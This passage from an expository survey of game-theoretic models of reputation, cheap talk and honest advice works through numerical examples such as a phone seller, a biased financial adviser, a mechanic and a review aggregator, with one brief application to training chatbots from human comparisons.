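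Bénabou and Laroque infer that, where the public can't easily verify honesty, the law may need to restrict trading by insiders to keep prices informative. Klumpp shows that having many informed traders can also help. If they all make announcements at once, no single announcement moves the price much, and the price afterward will probably be close to the asset's true value. A trader with good news then does best to buy beforehand and report the news truthfully. This works only when the traders' signals are independent, so that together they reveal the true value.

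*The Way People Lie in Markets* supports the idea that it matters whether a lie can pass for a mistake. In this experiment, experts made announcements to investors over a fixed number of rounds. Investors could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. Giving the experts a reputation to protect reduced the detectable lies but had no effect on the deniable ones. The theory would suggest at least some effect on deniable lies that raise the chance of a wrong call, since those still hurt the adviser. Competition between experts without reputations led to more of the risky lies.

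### Why the reputation eventually disappears

Under Bayes' rule, an adviser's reputation never falls to exactly zero, however many wrong calls the adviser makes, so the public never becomes certain that the adviser is an opportunist. But an opportunist's reputation does tend towards zero as the game goes on. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that the same happens in a wide class of games.

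In their main model, a long-lived player, either strategic or a commitment type, faces a series of short-run opponents. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Any observable outcome can follow any action, so no single outcome proves what the player did.
2. With enough observations, the opponents can identify any fixed action from the frequencies of the outcomes.
3. The opponents have only one best response to the commitment type's rule, and a strategic player facing that response would rather do something else.

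If the player is strategic, in every equilibrium the opponents' belief that they face the commitment type falls to zero with probability one. The adviser's situation has all three features needed for this result: a lie can turn out right and an honest report wrong, investors can infer the lying rate from the long-run share of right calls, and the adviser would rather lie when investors believe the reports.

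The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that investors never fully learned an opportunist's type, and that their belief that it was honest settled at some positive level. The belief can settle only if new calls no longer help distinguish the types, so investors must expect the opportunist to report as honestly as the honest type. They would then follow every report. But the opportunist would then lie, because one more wrong call would barely change a settled belief. Together, these lies would make its record visibly worse than an honest adviser's, and investors would learn its type after all.

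The first condition is essential. If opponents see every action and the commitment type never varies, a single departure reveals a strategic player and can trigger lasting punishment, so some equilibria sustain a reputation forever. Cripps and colleagues add that the theorem still applies when actions are visible but the commitment type randomises over all of them. In the base game, for instance, a buyer who discovers that a phone is bad knows the seller lied, but can't tell whether the seller is strategic or mechanically lies at a fixed rate.

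Their results also extend, under further conditions, to games with many commitment types or a long-lived opponent. A follow-up of the same year, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, studies the case where a player's reputation is private. In *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), by contrast, a strategic player never fully reveals its type, however often it has cheated, and can keep profiting from what its opponents don't know. Cripps and colleagues' theorem relies on a commitment type whose behaviour the strategic type will not copy forever. In games without one, different types may behave identically, in which case opponents can't learn which type they face.

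### How a patient sender can still profit

An example from Cripps and colleagues shows how much a temporary reputation can be worth. Their players are abstract, but we can think of them as a restaurant that either takes care or cuts corners, and diners who order either the expensive menu or the cheap one. When diners choose the expensive menu, the restaurant earns 2 by taking care and 3 by cutting corners. When they choose the cheap menu, it earns 0 by taking care and 1 by cutting corners. Diners want the expensive menu only if the restaurant takes care. Suppose a meal turns out well 80 percent of the time with care and 20 percent without.

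If diners know that the restaurant is strategic, even a patient one can earn at most about 1.67 per round in equilibrium. A theorem that Fudenberg and Levine published in 1992 implies that if diners think there is some chance that the restaurant always takes care, a sufficiently patient one earns nearly 2 or more in every equilibrium. Its reputation is still certain to disappear. Cripps and colleagues show that, under a further technical assumption, the game can very probably end with the restaurant cutting corners and the diners ordering the cheap menu in every round, which earns the restaurant only 1 per round.

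Both results hold because a discounted average gives more weight to early rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 500 rounds account for more than 99 percent of the total, so a collapse after that hardly matters to the restaurant at the start. With a factor of 0.999, they account for only 39 percent. A more patient restaurant therefore needs its reputation to last longer, and the 1992 theorem implies that it lasts long enough. The theorem applies to a fixed initial reputation as the player becomes more patient, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and let the game run until the reputation is too small to guarantee a player that patient anything. Late customers fare differently from early ones.

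### What can keep a reputation alive

Cripps and colleagues took their result to mean that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew the uncertainty about types. They cite several models in which the player's type changes at random over time. Suppose, for example, that after each call there is a 2 percent chance that the adviser's newsletter has changed hands unnoticed, and that a new owner is honest with probability 0.5. If the call itself leaves the reputation at β, the possible change of owner turns it into

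0.98β + 0.01

The reputation can never fall below 0.01 or rise above 0.99. Investors never finish learning, so correct predictions can rebuild a bad reputation, and the adviser can again have a reason to be honest. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* and *Reputation and Impermanent Types* are later studies of players whose types can change.

Forgetting has a similar effect. If investors see only an adviser's last five calls, five right calls in a row hide every earlier mistake. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) discusses the reputation cycles that Liu and Skrzypacz found in 2014, in which a player runs down its reputation and later restores it. These cycles occur only if the player is patient enough, because restoring a reputation requires an action with a lower payoff in the current round, whatever the opponent does. An impatient player that has lost its reputation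 has no incentive to rebuild it, even if a few rounds of good behaviour would be enough.

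## An honest adviser who lies to seem unbiased: Morris's model of 2001

The friend in Sobel's model and the honest adviser in Bénabou and Laroque's tell the truth by assumption. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) let the honest adviser choose its reports too, and found that it may lie to protect its reputation.

Morris's opening example is a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken, even though she cares only about good policy.

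### The two-period model

Morris also gives the example of a financial adviser and an investor, which is easier to put into numbers. In each of two periods, an asset is equally likely to be good (state 1) or bad (state 0). The adviser sees a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, then says "buy" or "don't buy". The investor chooses how much to invest and loses the squared distance between that amount and the state, so her best choice is to invest an amount equal to the probability she assigns to the asset being good. She then learns the state.

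An unbiased adviser has the same preferences as the investor. A biased adviser, perhaps with surplus stock to sell, wants the investor to invest as much as possible whatever the state. The adviser's reputation, λ, is the probability the investor assigns to the adviser being unbiased, which starts at 0.5.

In the second period there is no later trust to protect. The unbiased adviser reports its signal and the biased one always says "buy". "Don't buy" can then come only from an unbiased adviser, and the investor puts in 0.2. After "buy" she puts in

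(1 − 0.2λ) / (2 − λ)

which is 0.5 for a reputation of 0, 0.6 for 0.5 and 0.8 for 1. Both kinds of adviser therefore want a good reputation. The biased adviser wants it because it raises the investment. The unbiased adviser wants it because a favourable signal justifies investing 0.8, and a suspicious investor puts in less.

### How a correct report can damage a reputation

Suppose the unbiased adviser also reports its signal in the first period. The biased adviser must then say "buy" more often than the unbiased one, which makes "buy" evidence of bias. If it didn't say "buy" more often, saying "buy" wouldn't hurt its reputation, and it would do so every time.

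Take a biased adviser that always says "buy", and an asset that turns out to be good. An unbiased adviser would have recommended it with probability 0.8 and a biased one with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the adviser's reputation becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The adviser was right, but its reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.44. The table shows the other cases, and the same calculation for a biased adviser that says "buy" after only half of its unfavourable signals.

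| Message | State | Reputation if the biased adviser always says "buy" | Reputation if it lies about half its unfavourable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't buy" | good or bad | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "Buy" | good | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| "Buy" | bad | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The adviser's reputation falls after "buy" whatever the outcome, though the outcome affects how far. Even an adviser that knew the asset was good would have a better reputation after advising against it. In Bénabou and Laroque's model, by contrast, correct advice always improves the adviser's reputation, because the opportunistic adviser there gains by reversing its signal in either direction.

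### Why information stops

If the biased adviser gives the two periods equal weight, it always says "buy" in the first, because that raises the investment by 0.4 immediately and lowers it by at most 0.26 later.

If an unbiased adviser with a favourable signal says "buy", the investor puts in 0.6 and her expected loss is 0.20. If it says "don't buy", she puts in only 0.2 and her expected loss is 0.52. The false warning therefore raises the expected loss for both of them by 0.32 in the first period. But it raises the adviser's reputation to 1, which reduces the expected loss in the second period by 0.026 for each unit of weight on that period. The lie is worthwhile if the second decision matters more than about 12.4 times as much as the first.

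One might expect the unbiased adviser to respond by lying now and then. The next table shows why this doesn't settle the matter.

| How often the unbiased adviser passes on a favourable signal | Investment after "buy" | Investment after "don't buy" | Present cost of a false warning | Later gain, per unit of weight | Relative weight at which lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.0258 | 12.4 |
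| 90% | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.0270 | 9.4 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.204 | 0.0284 | 7.2 |

Once the investor expects some false warnings, she reacts less to "don't buy", so another false warning does less harm. "Buy" is also more likely to have come from a biased adviser, so saying it hurts the adviser's reputation more. Both effects make lying more attractive the more the investor expects it. If the unbiased adviser never said "buy", the word would identify a biased adviser and convey nothing about the asset, so the biased adviser would stop saying it too. When the second decision matters more than 12.4 times as much as the first, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the advice conveys no information.

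Morris proved more generally that, for any weights the biased adviser gives the two periods, every first-period equilibrium is babbling if the second period matters enough to the unbiased adviser. The effort to look unbiased then also fails, because both types send each message equally often and the investor learns nothing about the adviser's type.

The biased adviser's patience also matters. If the future became more important to both types at the same rate, the biased adviser would imitate the unbiased one more and more closely, and saying "buy" would do little damage to an adviser's reputation. In this example, honest reporting by the unbiased adviser would then remain an equilibrium however much the future mattered. Honesty breaks down only if the unbiased adviser cares much more about later decisions than about the present one, and the biased type it could be mistaken for does not.

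The unbiased adviser's immediate interest is to tell the truth, so the naive strategy, in the sense used for the phone seller, is now the honest one. This adviser has a reason to lie only if it looks ahead, whereas Sobel's enemy had a reason to tell the truth only if it looked ahead.

### Who loses, and when the investor would prefer an adviser with no future

The investor and the unbiased adviser have the same preferences, so both lose. To measure the loss, Morris compares the game with one in which a different decision maker takes over in the second period and can't see what happened in the first, so the adviser has no reputation to build.

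Morris identifies three effects of letting the investor learn about the adviser. Two of them help her. Under the discipline effect, a biased adviser may give less biased advice to protect its reputation, and under the sorting effect, the investor may find out whether the adviser is biased. The third, the political correctness effect, hurts her because the unbiased adviser withholds what it knows. Any of the three effects can dominate.

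In the example, an investor without advice would lose 0.25 per period on average. With an adviser that has no future, she loses 0.22 in each period. If she can track the adviser's reputation and the unbiased adviser remains honest, she still loses 0.22 in the first period, but sorting reduces her loss in the second to 0.213. There is no discipline effect, because the biased adviser always says "buy". If the first decision has a weight of 1 and the second a weight just under 12.4, this small improvement is worth 0.08 to her. If the second weight is slightly above 12.4, the first-period advice becomes worthless, her first-period loss rises to 0.25, and she enters the second period knowing no more about the adviser than before. She would then be 0.03 better off if the adviser had no future with her.

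Morris's result guarantees babbling only when the present decision is minor compared with later ones, which limits the harm because the information is lost where it matters least. A longer relationship does not necessarily solve the problem. Morris gives an example with an unlimited number of periods in which even an extremely patient unbiased adviser cannot always be truthful in equilibrium.

### What the result depends on

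Morris's result depends on the investor knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. In Sobel's model, the enemy wants the receiver to be wrong in either state, so no particular message is suspect. Morris notes that the friend in that model would tell the truth even if it were free to lie. Honest reporting is also possible if the adviser might be biased in either direction, at least when there are only two signals.

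The result also depends on noise in the adviser's signal. If the signal were always right, the investor could treat any report that failed to match the state as proof of bias, and both types would report truthfully if they cared enough about the second period. An adviser who could later show what signal it had seen could defend itself in a similar way. The model therefore fits advice based on expert judgement better than reports of checkable facts.

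Finally, the unbiased adviser values truth only for its effect on decisions. An adviser who also disliked lying itself would be worse off for giving a false warning even if the investor ignored it, so the slide in the second table would be less likely to continue to the end.

### Losing customers by trying to look honest

In Morris's model, the receiver still hears the adviser in the second period, however badly the first went. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) studies a mechanic whose customers can refuse to hire him. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Each customer comes once and sees the mechanic's past repairs, but not what those cars needed. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, while a good one wants what the customer wants. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −2,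 and the mechanic is bad with probability 0.1. If a good mechanic always made the right repair, each engine replacement would double the odds that the mechanic is bad, and after five in a row nobody would hire him. So after four in a row, a patient good mechanic will give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine, to prove that he isn't bad. The customer foresees this and stays away. The fourth replacement now ends the business, so the same reasoning applies after three, and so on back to the first customer.

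Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, gives the condition for this unravelling. If customers always hire a mechanic they know is good, no customer ever hires a mechanic whose discount factor is above a cutoff (0.75 with these payoffs). Without that assumption, some hiring can occur, but the good mechanic's payoff still tends to zero as he becomes more patient. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, showed that the result survives if customers receive accurate but imperfect reports of the results of earlier repairs. It fails if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic is committed to honest repairs, or if he can prove himself with a costly gift instead of a wrong repair. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can also be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives, so the problem arises partly because the customer is new each time.

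### Wanting to look able

An adviser whom nobody suspects of bias can still have a reason to misreport. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert who cares only about seeming well informed, and an evaluator who checks each report against the state. Suppose an analyst is right either 90 or 60 percent of the time, with equal probability, and does not know which. If the evaluator expects honesty, a right call raises the probability of high ability from 0.5 to 0.6, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.2. The analyst therefore makes the prediction most likely to be right. If everyone already thinks a share has an 80 percent chance of rising, an unfavourable signal lowers that only to 57 percent, so the analyst still predicts a rise. The evaluator knows this and learns nothing from the prediction. The analyst can be honest here only if the prior probability of the more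 likely outcome is at most 75 percent, the analyst's average accuracy. With finely graded signals, Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that complete honesty is impossible except in special cases, and in their main examples experts who expect to be believed lean towards what people already think. Experts can still convey some information, but only coarsely. In an earlier working paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), they found that an expert could at best convey the direction of its information, not its strength.

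An expert who wants to appear competent avoids surprising messages, even though one that proved correct would improve the expert's reputation. Morris's adviser, who wants to appear unbiased, avoids the message that a biased adviser would favour, and sending it hurts the adviser's reputation even if it proves correct.

### Payments and a second speaker

Morris, and Ottaviani and Sørensen in their main analysis, rule out paying the adviser for accuracy. Two later papers study organisations, where such payments are possible. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) gives the adviser a material stake proportional to the organisation's, so any remaining distortion must come from the adviser's concern about its reputation for ability. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) examines how an expert's standing affects its willingness to recommend risk, and proposes encouraging experiments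 with a bonus paid only for success. In that model, stricter vetting of recommendations has a less obvious drawback, because when fewer risky projects go ahead, the organisation learns more slowly how good its expert is.

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, also study cheap talk but add a second speaker. One speaker is an expert who knows the state, a number between −1 and 1, and the other is a "quack" who knows nothing. A judge with a rough idea of the state hears both and selects the one she thinks is the expert. If only one report fits what she knows, she has found the expert. If both fit, she is indifferent. Breaking the tie at random would reward moderate claims, which are less likely to conflict with her information, and speakers would again be drawn towards the expected report, as Ottaviani and Sørensen described. In the judge's best equilibrium, she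 favours the more extreme report. This exactly offsets the advantage of moderation, so the expert tells the truth, and the judge could not identify the expert more often even by committing to a rule in advance.

The leading application is the training of AI chatbots by people who compare two answers and reward one. The model predicts that a chatbot with access to the relevant facts will report them truthfully, and that any invented answers will come from the one without access. However, adding a second speaker addresses only doubts about what a speaker knows. Both speakers in the model want only to be selected and don't care what the judge does with the information, so a second one would not reassure an investor who wonders whether her adviser has stock to sell.

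## A sender judged on a public record: Best and Quigley, and later work on what the record shows

In the models of Sobel, Bénabou and Laroque, and Morris, past reports matter because the receiver is unsure what type of sender she faces. Here there is no such doubt, because everybody knows that the phone seller in the base game wants to sell every phone, good or bad. The seller meets a new buyer each round, and each buyer can look up what it told earlier buyers and what the phones were actually like. Best and Quigley asked whether a patient seller could then earn as much as one committed to a reporting rule, which in the base game means 0.6 sales per round. The answer depends on what the record contains, and a complete record works poorly for the seller.

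### Honesty under the threat of permanent disbelief

Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, start with the simplest arrangement, in which buyers believe the seller until it calls a bad phone good, and after that no buyer believes it again. Buyers have no reason to abandon this threat, because babbling is an equilibrium of every round.

In the base game an honest seller makes 0.3 sales per round on average. If the phone is bad, a lie earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. The truth earns 0 now and an average of 0.3 in every later round, which is worth 0.3δ/(1 − δ) to a seller with discount factor δ. The seller therefore tells the truth if

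0.3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

or δ ≥ 1/1.3, about 0.77. For a general prior μ the threshold is 1/(1 + μ), so a seller needs more patience when good phones are rare. If only one phone in ten is good, the discount factor has to be at least 0.91.

The seller's strategy here is stationary. The seller never lies, but only because of the threat, and earns half of what it would earn with commitment.

### Why occasional lies earn nothing extra

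Buyers would tolerate a lying rate of up to 3/7, but even a patient seller can't simply lie at that rate and keep its customers, because nothing would hold it to the rate. To lie about some bad phones and not others, the seller must be equally willing to lie and to tell the truth. Only a lie brings a sale, so each lie must cost the seller exactly one sale's worth of later business. Distrust must therefore follow every lie, including those that buyers expected and didn't object to.

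This puts a ceiling on what the seller can earn. Let V be its highest average payoff per round in any equilibrium. When the phone is good, the seller earns at most 1 now and V per round from then on. When the phone is bad and buyers still believe the message "good", telling the truth must be one of the seller's best choices, so the seller does no better than 0 now and V per round later. Weighting the present round by 1 − δ and the future by δ gives

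V ≤ (1 − δ) × 0.3 + δV

which simplifies to V ≤ 0.3. Rounds in which buyers ignore the messages earn 0 and can't raise the average. The ceiling is the same for every discount factor below 1, so more patience doesn't help.

Partial lying is still possible, but it leads to what Best and Quigley call trust cycles, in which buyers believe the seller until it lies, ignore it for a while, and then believe it again. Each round of distrust lowers a very patient seller's payoff by 0.3, so about 3.3 rounds cancel the gain from one lie. The average number of rounds need not be whole, because a public lottery can decide when trust resumes. The table shows the long-run results.

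| Lying rate while buyers trust the seller | Sales per round of trust | Share of rounds spent in distrust | Seller's overall average | Buyers' overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 32% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 3/7 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The seller in the last row sells twice as many phones while buyers trust it, but sells nothing half the time. Buyers would much prefer the first row, but the seller is indifferent because demand in the base game is all-or-nothing. The 2017 version of *Persuasion for the long run* also considers buyers who differ in how much persuading they need, so that sales rise smoothly with belief. In effect, the seller keeps only what it earns on good phones, because the sales it loses while buyers distrust it offset what it earns on bad ones. With these buyers, it does best by never lying, which makes the word "good" as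 convincing as possible.

Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, had already proved the general result behind the ceiling. They studied a long-lived player facing a series of short-run opponents, who see its past actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. If the opponents cooperate only when the long-lived player randomises, its average payoff can't exceed what it would get from the least profitable action in the mixture. In one of their examples, a player mixes equally between two actions that earn 4 and 2. The player could average 3 if opponents could inspect the randomisation afterwards, but when they see only the action, it can average no more than 2, however patient it is.

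This result requires short-run opponents, because the threat of later punishment can make a long-lived opponent cooperate with a player who never randomises.

Best and Quigley applied the bound to messages. In each state, the sender can earn no more than the payoff from the least profitable message it is supposed to send. Apart from exceptional cases, repetition with a complete and accurate record therefore matches the commitment payoff only if the best committed rule never randomises. Repetition lets the think tank from the first section earn 3/2 by recommending the better reform every time, but not its commitment payoff of 5/3, which would require randomising.

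Fudenberg and colleagues found that the loss disappears in one case, when the player gives every round equal weight, however distant. A finite period of distrust doesn't affect such a player's long-run average, so keeping the player indifferent doesn't reduce that player's payoff. In the base game, the ceiling is 0.3 for any discount factor below 1, but it would rise to 0.6 for this player.

### A coin under a cup

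A seller can exceed the ceiling if later buyers can check its randomisation. Best and Quigley suggest using a coin and a cup for this. Before learning the state, the seller shakes the coin under the cup, looks at it and leaves it there. The seller then learns the state and sends a message. After deciding whether to buy, the buyer lifts the cup and adds the result to the public record.

In the base game, a random number between 0 and 1 replaces the coin. The seller may call a bad phone good only if the number is below 3/7. The buyer can't see the number before deciding, so for her the message "good" is true half the time, as under commitment. Later buyers can see whether each lie was permitted, and they punish only lies that weren't. The seller never tells those, so he is never punished and earns 0.6 per round.

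The scheme also requires less patience than honest selling does. An unpermitted lie earns 1 now and loses 0.6 in every later round, so the scheme works if the discount factor is at least 1/1.6, or about 0.63. Best and Quigley point out that cryptographers already have a tool for this, a "commitment scheme" that fixes a value now and reveals it later.

### When reviews are sometimes wrong

Up to this point, buyers have learned the truth about every phone. Suppose instead that they rely on reviews, each of which is right with probability p. A lie now leads to a bad review only with probability p, so the distrust that follows a bad review has to cost the seller 1/p to offset the gain from lying. But an honest seller of a good phone also gets a bad review with probability 1 − p and suffers the same penalty. Its average payoff falls to

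0.3 × (1 − (1 − p)/p) = 0.3(2p − 1)/p

That is 0.27 if 90 percent of reviews are right, 0.20 if 75 percent are, and 0.10 if 60 percent are. The coin and cup mechanism reduces this waste, because buyers overlook a bad review whenever the random number permitted a lie. But buyers still wrongly distrust the seller after some honest reports of good phones, so the seller earns less than 0.6. If 75 percent of reviews are right, it earns about 0.54.

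Buyers can't solve this problem by judging the seller on the whole record. Since a few undeserved bad reviews out of a thousand prove nothing, they could punish the seller only when the share of bad reviews became suspiciously high. But such a test always leaves some rounds in which one more lie wouldn't change the result. A buyer who can see the full record can work out when those rounds are, and won't believe the seller in them. She will believe the seller only if she is sure that a lie to her in that round would be punished enough to deter it. The punishments must therefore follow individual reviews again, with the same waste as before.

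### A rating that hides the details

The remedy in *Persuasion for the long run* is to show buyers less. A "review aggregator", such as an online marketplace, collects the reviews and publishes only a rating, good or bad. A good rating lasts for a long phase of fixed length, after which the aggregator compares the seller's reports with the reviews. If the seller passes, another good phase begins. If it fails, its rating is bad for a set number of rounds, during which buyers ignore the seller. Buyers don't know when the next test is due.

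Suppose for simplicity that reviews are accurate, that a phase covers 1,000 phones, and that the seller passes if it has called no more than 290 bad phones good. A seller with any impatience lies early. It calls every phone good until it has lied 290 times, which takes about 414 phones, and is honest for the rest of the phase. A buyer who knew she was among the first 414 would refuse to buy, because only 30 percent of those phones are good. But buyers see only the rating, so they can't tell where they are in the phase. The seller says "good" about 590 times per phase, and about 300 of those messages are true, so a buyer who hears "good" puts the chance of a good phone at 51 percent and buys. The seller passes every test and averages 0.59 sales per round.

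The seller's conduct depends on how many lies remain, but the buyer can respond only to the average. As the phase gets longer and the limit gets closer to 300 in 1,000, the seller's payoff approaches 0.6.

Mistaken reviews do less damage here because chance variation averages out over a long phase. Chance can easily move the share of bad reviews by 5 percentage points in 100 rounds, but by only about half a point in 10,000. The aggregator can therefore set a test that catches sustained lying but that a seller who follows the rule nearly always passes. Individual reviews need only be more reliable than a coin toss. The published version of *Persuasion for the long run* (2024) extends the result to any pattern of communication that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk. Coarse summaries can support all these patterns without punishments that lower payoffs.

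The scheme requires a very patient seller. In the example, a seller that has used up its 290 lies still has nearly 600 phones to go before the test. The prospect of permanent disbelief that far away would stop it from lying again if its discount factor were 0.999, but not if it were 0.99. The aggregator also has to follow its own rule. Best and Quigley suggest that it could prove this by publishing the full history after each phase, and they regard this as a weaker form of commitment than asking the seller to bind itself before it knows the state.

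Buyers don't necessarily benefit from a rating. The aggregator can set the test to allow anything from near-complete honesty to a lying rate just below 3/7. If reviews are poor, a complete record supports little useful communication, and a rating can help both buyers and sellers. If reviews are nearly perfect, a complete record can already support honesty, and Best and Quigley conclude that a profit-seeking platform is then almost certain to help sellers at buyers' expense. In their model, the platform earns a share of sellers' profits and sets a stricter test if buyers are quick to leave after a bad deal.

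Best and Quigley also connect the theory to a 2002 rule from an American association of securities dealers, which required brokerages to disclose what share of their recommendations were "buy", "hold" or "sell". The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 percent to 51 percent almost immediately and to 42 percent by the following year, and prices began to react more strongly to each "buy". This fits the idea that publishing totals can discipline advice, but it is weak evidence for the aggregator, since investors would probably take a scarcer "buy" more seriously under many other theories. Best and Quigley acknowledge that their model also has equilibria in which the rule changes nothing or makes matters worse.

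### Counting messages without checking them

Under the brokerage rule, unlike with the aggregator, the published total doesn't show whether the advice was right. Could buyers discipline a seller just by counting how often it says "good"?

Best and Quigley doubted that limiting a seller's "good" messages would make them informative. A seller allowed 60 "good" messages for every 100 phones will use them on the first 60 phones, regardless of their quality, because it wants the money sooner. The messages then contain no information, and hiding the buyer's place in the sequence doesn't help. An allowance works better for a brokerage that advises many clients at once. The brokerage gains nothing by favouring one client over another, so it may as well give its "buy" recommendations to the clients for whom they are right and hand out the rest at random.

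Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, reached a more favourable conclusion for messages sent one after another. In the model, a single receiver makes all the decisions. She never learns the past states, and the sender never learns what she did, just as an investment adviser may not know whether a client followed the recommendations.

In the base game, the method divides play into long blocks and gives each message a quota, 60 percent for "good" and 40 percent for "bad". The receiver follows the messages until one of them reaches its quota, then treats any further use of that message as the other one. She therefore buys exactly 60 percent of the phones in every block, whatever the seller does. Since lying can't increase the number of sales, the seller may as well follow the 3/7 rule, which earns it 0.6.

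This works because the seller cares only about how many phones it sells. If it made a larger profit on bad phones, it could gain by calling bad phones good and good phones bad while keeping the totals at 60 and 40, and the receiver would not notice. Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies this kind of deviation in a game with one round. The sender can adopt any reporting rule that leaves the overall frequency of each message unchanged, and persuasion is credible if no such change would benefit the sender. Jain shows that a receiver who counts messages over time imposes the same restriction. When each state is independent of the last, as in the base game, the only payoffs possible in Jain's sense of equilibrium are averages of the payoffs from credible persuasion. When states are correlated over time, the receiver can also check patterns, such as how often the same message comes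 twice in a row, and this can rule out further deviations.

The result depends on the definition of equilibrium. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which requires only that neither player, if sufficiently patient, could gain more than a small amount on average by changing strategy. Both players in the base game need this room to depart slightly from their best choice.

- **The receiver** sometimes has to buy a phone that the seller has just called bad, because the "bad" quota has run out. In a block of 100 rounds she has to override the message about four times on average. In a block of 10,000, this happens in only about 0.4 percent of rounds.
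- **The seller** can still gain a little by making its sales early. In a block of 100, doing so brings the average sale forward by about 20 rounds, which is worth roughly 2 percent to a seller with a discount factor of 0.999.

Jain contrasts the result with a 2022 result by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who required every choice to be exactly optimal. In their model, repetition without feedback doesn't help a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state. In the base game, the seller earns 0.6 by Jain's standard and 0 by theirs. A receiver who always took the better action would never enforce a quota, and a seller that cared about a 2 percent gain would stop sending useful messages. Whether counting works in practice depends on whether people ignore gains that small, which can't be determined from either theory.

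### When frequencies are enough to build a reputation

Even where counting works, Jain's result, like Best and Quigley's, shows only that a good outcome is possible, because babbling is always another equilibrium. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) looked for conditions that guarantee a patient sender nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. They bring back hidden types, with some chance that the sender mechanically follows the best committed rule, and receivers in their model see only past messages or actions. When receivers can also see past states, hidden types are another route to 0.6.

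In their opening example, a country wants to deter attacks by letting others know that it will fight if attacked and hold back if not. Potential attackers can see how often it has fought, but not whether it had detected an attack each time. If it has fought half the time, it may have been responding to attacks or fighting at random, which would not deter anyone.

Luo and Wolitzky found that the outcome depends on whether fighting hurts the country less after it detects an attack or when it detects none. If fighting hurts less after a detected attack, a strategic country that fights half the time will fight after attacks. Observers know this, so they can infer from the frequency alone when the country fights, and a patient country can secure the full benefit of deterrence. If fighting hurts less when no attack is detected, observers expect the opposite pattern, and a country they think is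 almost certainly strategic gets little more than it could in a single round against an opponent who attacks.

They call a rule "confound-defeating" if it is the sender's single best way of producing those frequencies against every reasonable response by receivers. Ordinary cheap talk doesn't meet this condition. The phone seller can say "good" 60 times in 100 by saying it of all 30 good phones and 30 bad ones, or of 60 phones chosen at random. Because the messages cost nothing, both methods earn the seller the same amount against any given response from buyers, and buyers who see only the total can't tell which one the seller is using.

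A small cost of lying is enough to change this. Say the seller loses 0.01 each time it calls a bad phone good, perhaps because it feels uncomfortable. Choosing phones at random means about 42 lies per 100 phones. Covering all the good phones first means only 30, and no other method of saying "good" 60 times needs fewer. A strategic seller that wants to say "good" that often will therefore do it in the informative way. (The guarantee allows for buyers who refuse when they are indifferent, so the rule has to lie slightly less than three times in seven.)

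Jain's quotas reach 0.6 in the base game because the seller doesn't care which phones it calls good. Luo and Wolitzky's result requires the seller to care at least slightly, and in the right direction. It also requires buyers to think the mechanical type that follows the informative rule is possible. If buyers think another mechanical type is also possible, one that says "good" at random 60 percent of the time, the result holds only if they consider it sufficiently less likely than the first.

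### Would long-lived partners carry out the punishment?

Permanent disbelief harms both sides, reducing the seller's average payoff from 0.3 to 0 and the buyer's from 1.00 to 0.70 in the base game. If the buyer is a long-term customer, both would gain by agreeing after a lie to forget it and start again. But a seller who expects to be forgiven loses nothing by lying, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

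Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, worked out which agreements survive this objection when both players are long-lived. They used a fairly weak standard, which requires that an equilibrium never lead to a situation that both players would like to exchange for another in the same equilibrium. They proved that no equilibrium meeting this standard gives the receiver close to her best payoff. If the receiver already gets her best payoff, any punishment that hurts the sender also hurts her, so she will want to call it off.

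A punishment is believable only if the receiver gains from it or at least loses nothing. She can arrange this by being generous beforehand. Suppose the seller always tells the truth, and the buyer purchases every good phone and 30 percent of the phones the seller admits are bad. The seller averages 0.51 and the buyer 0.79. If the seller lies, then for a time the buyer stops buying phones described as bad and buys only 30 percent of those described as good. The seller then averages 0.09 if it tells the truth and 0.30 if it calls every phone good, both less than before. The buyer still averages 0.79, because she no longer buys phones she knows are bad, so she has no reason to cut the punishment short.

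The punishment works only if the buyer normally accepts enough of the admittedly bad phones. If she took only 10 percent of them, she would average 0.93. To do as well during the punishment, she would have to buy at least 77 percent of the phones described as good. The seller could then call every phone good and average 0.77, far more than its usual 0.37, so it would not be punished. By the same calculation, the buyer has to accept at least about 23 percent of the bad phones, so her average can't exceed about 0.84.

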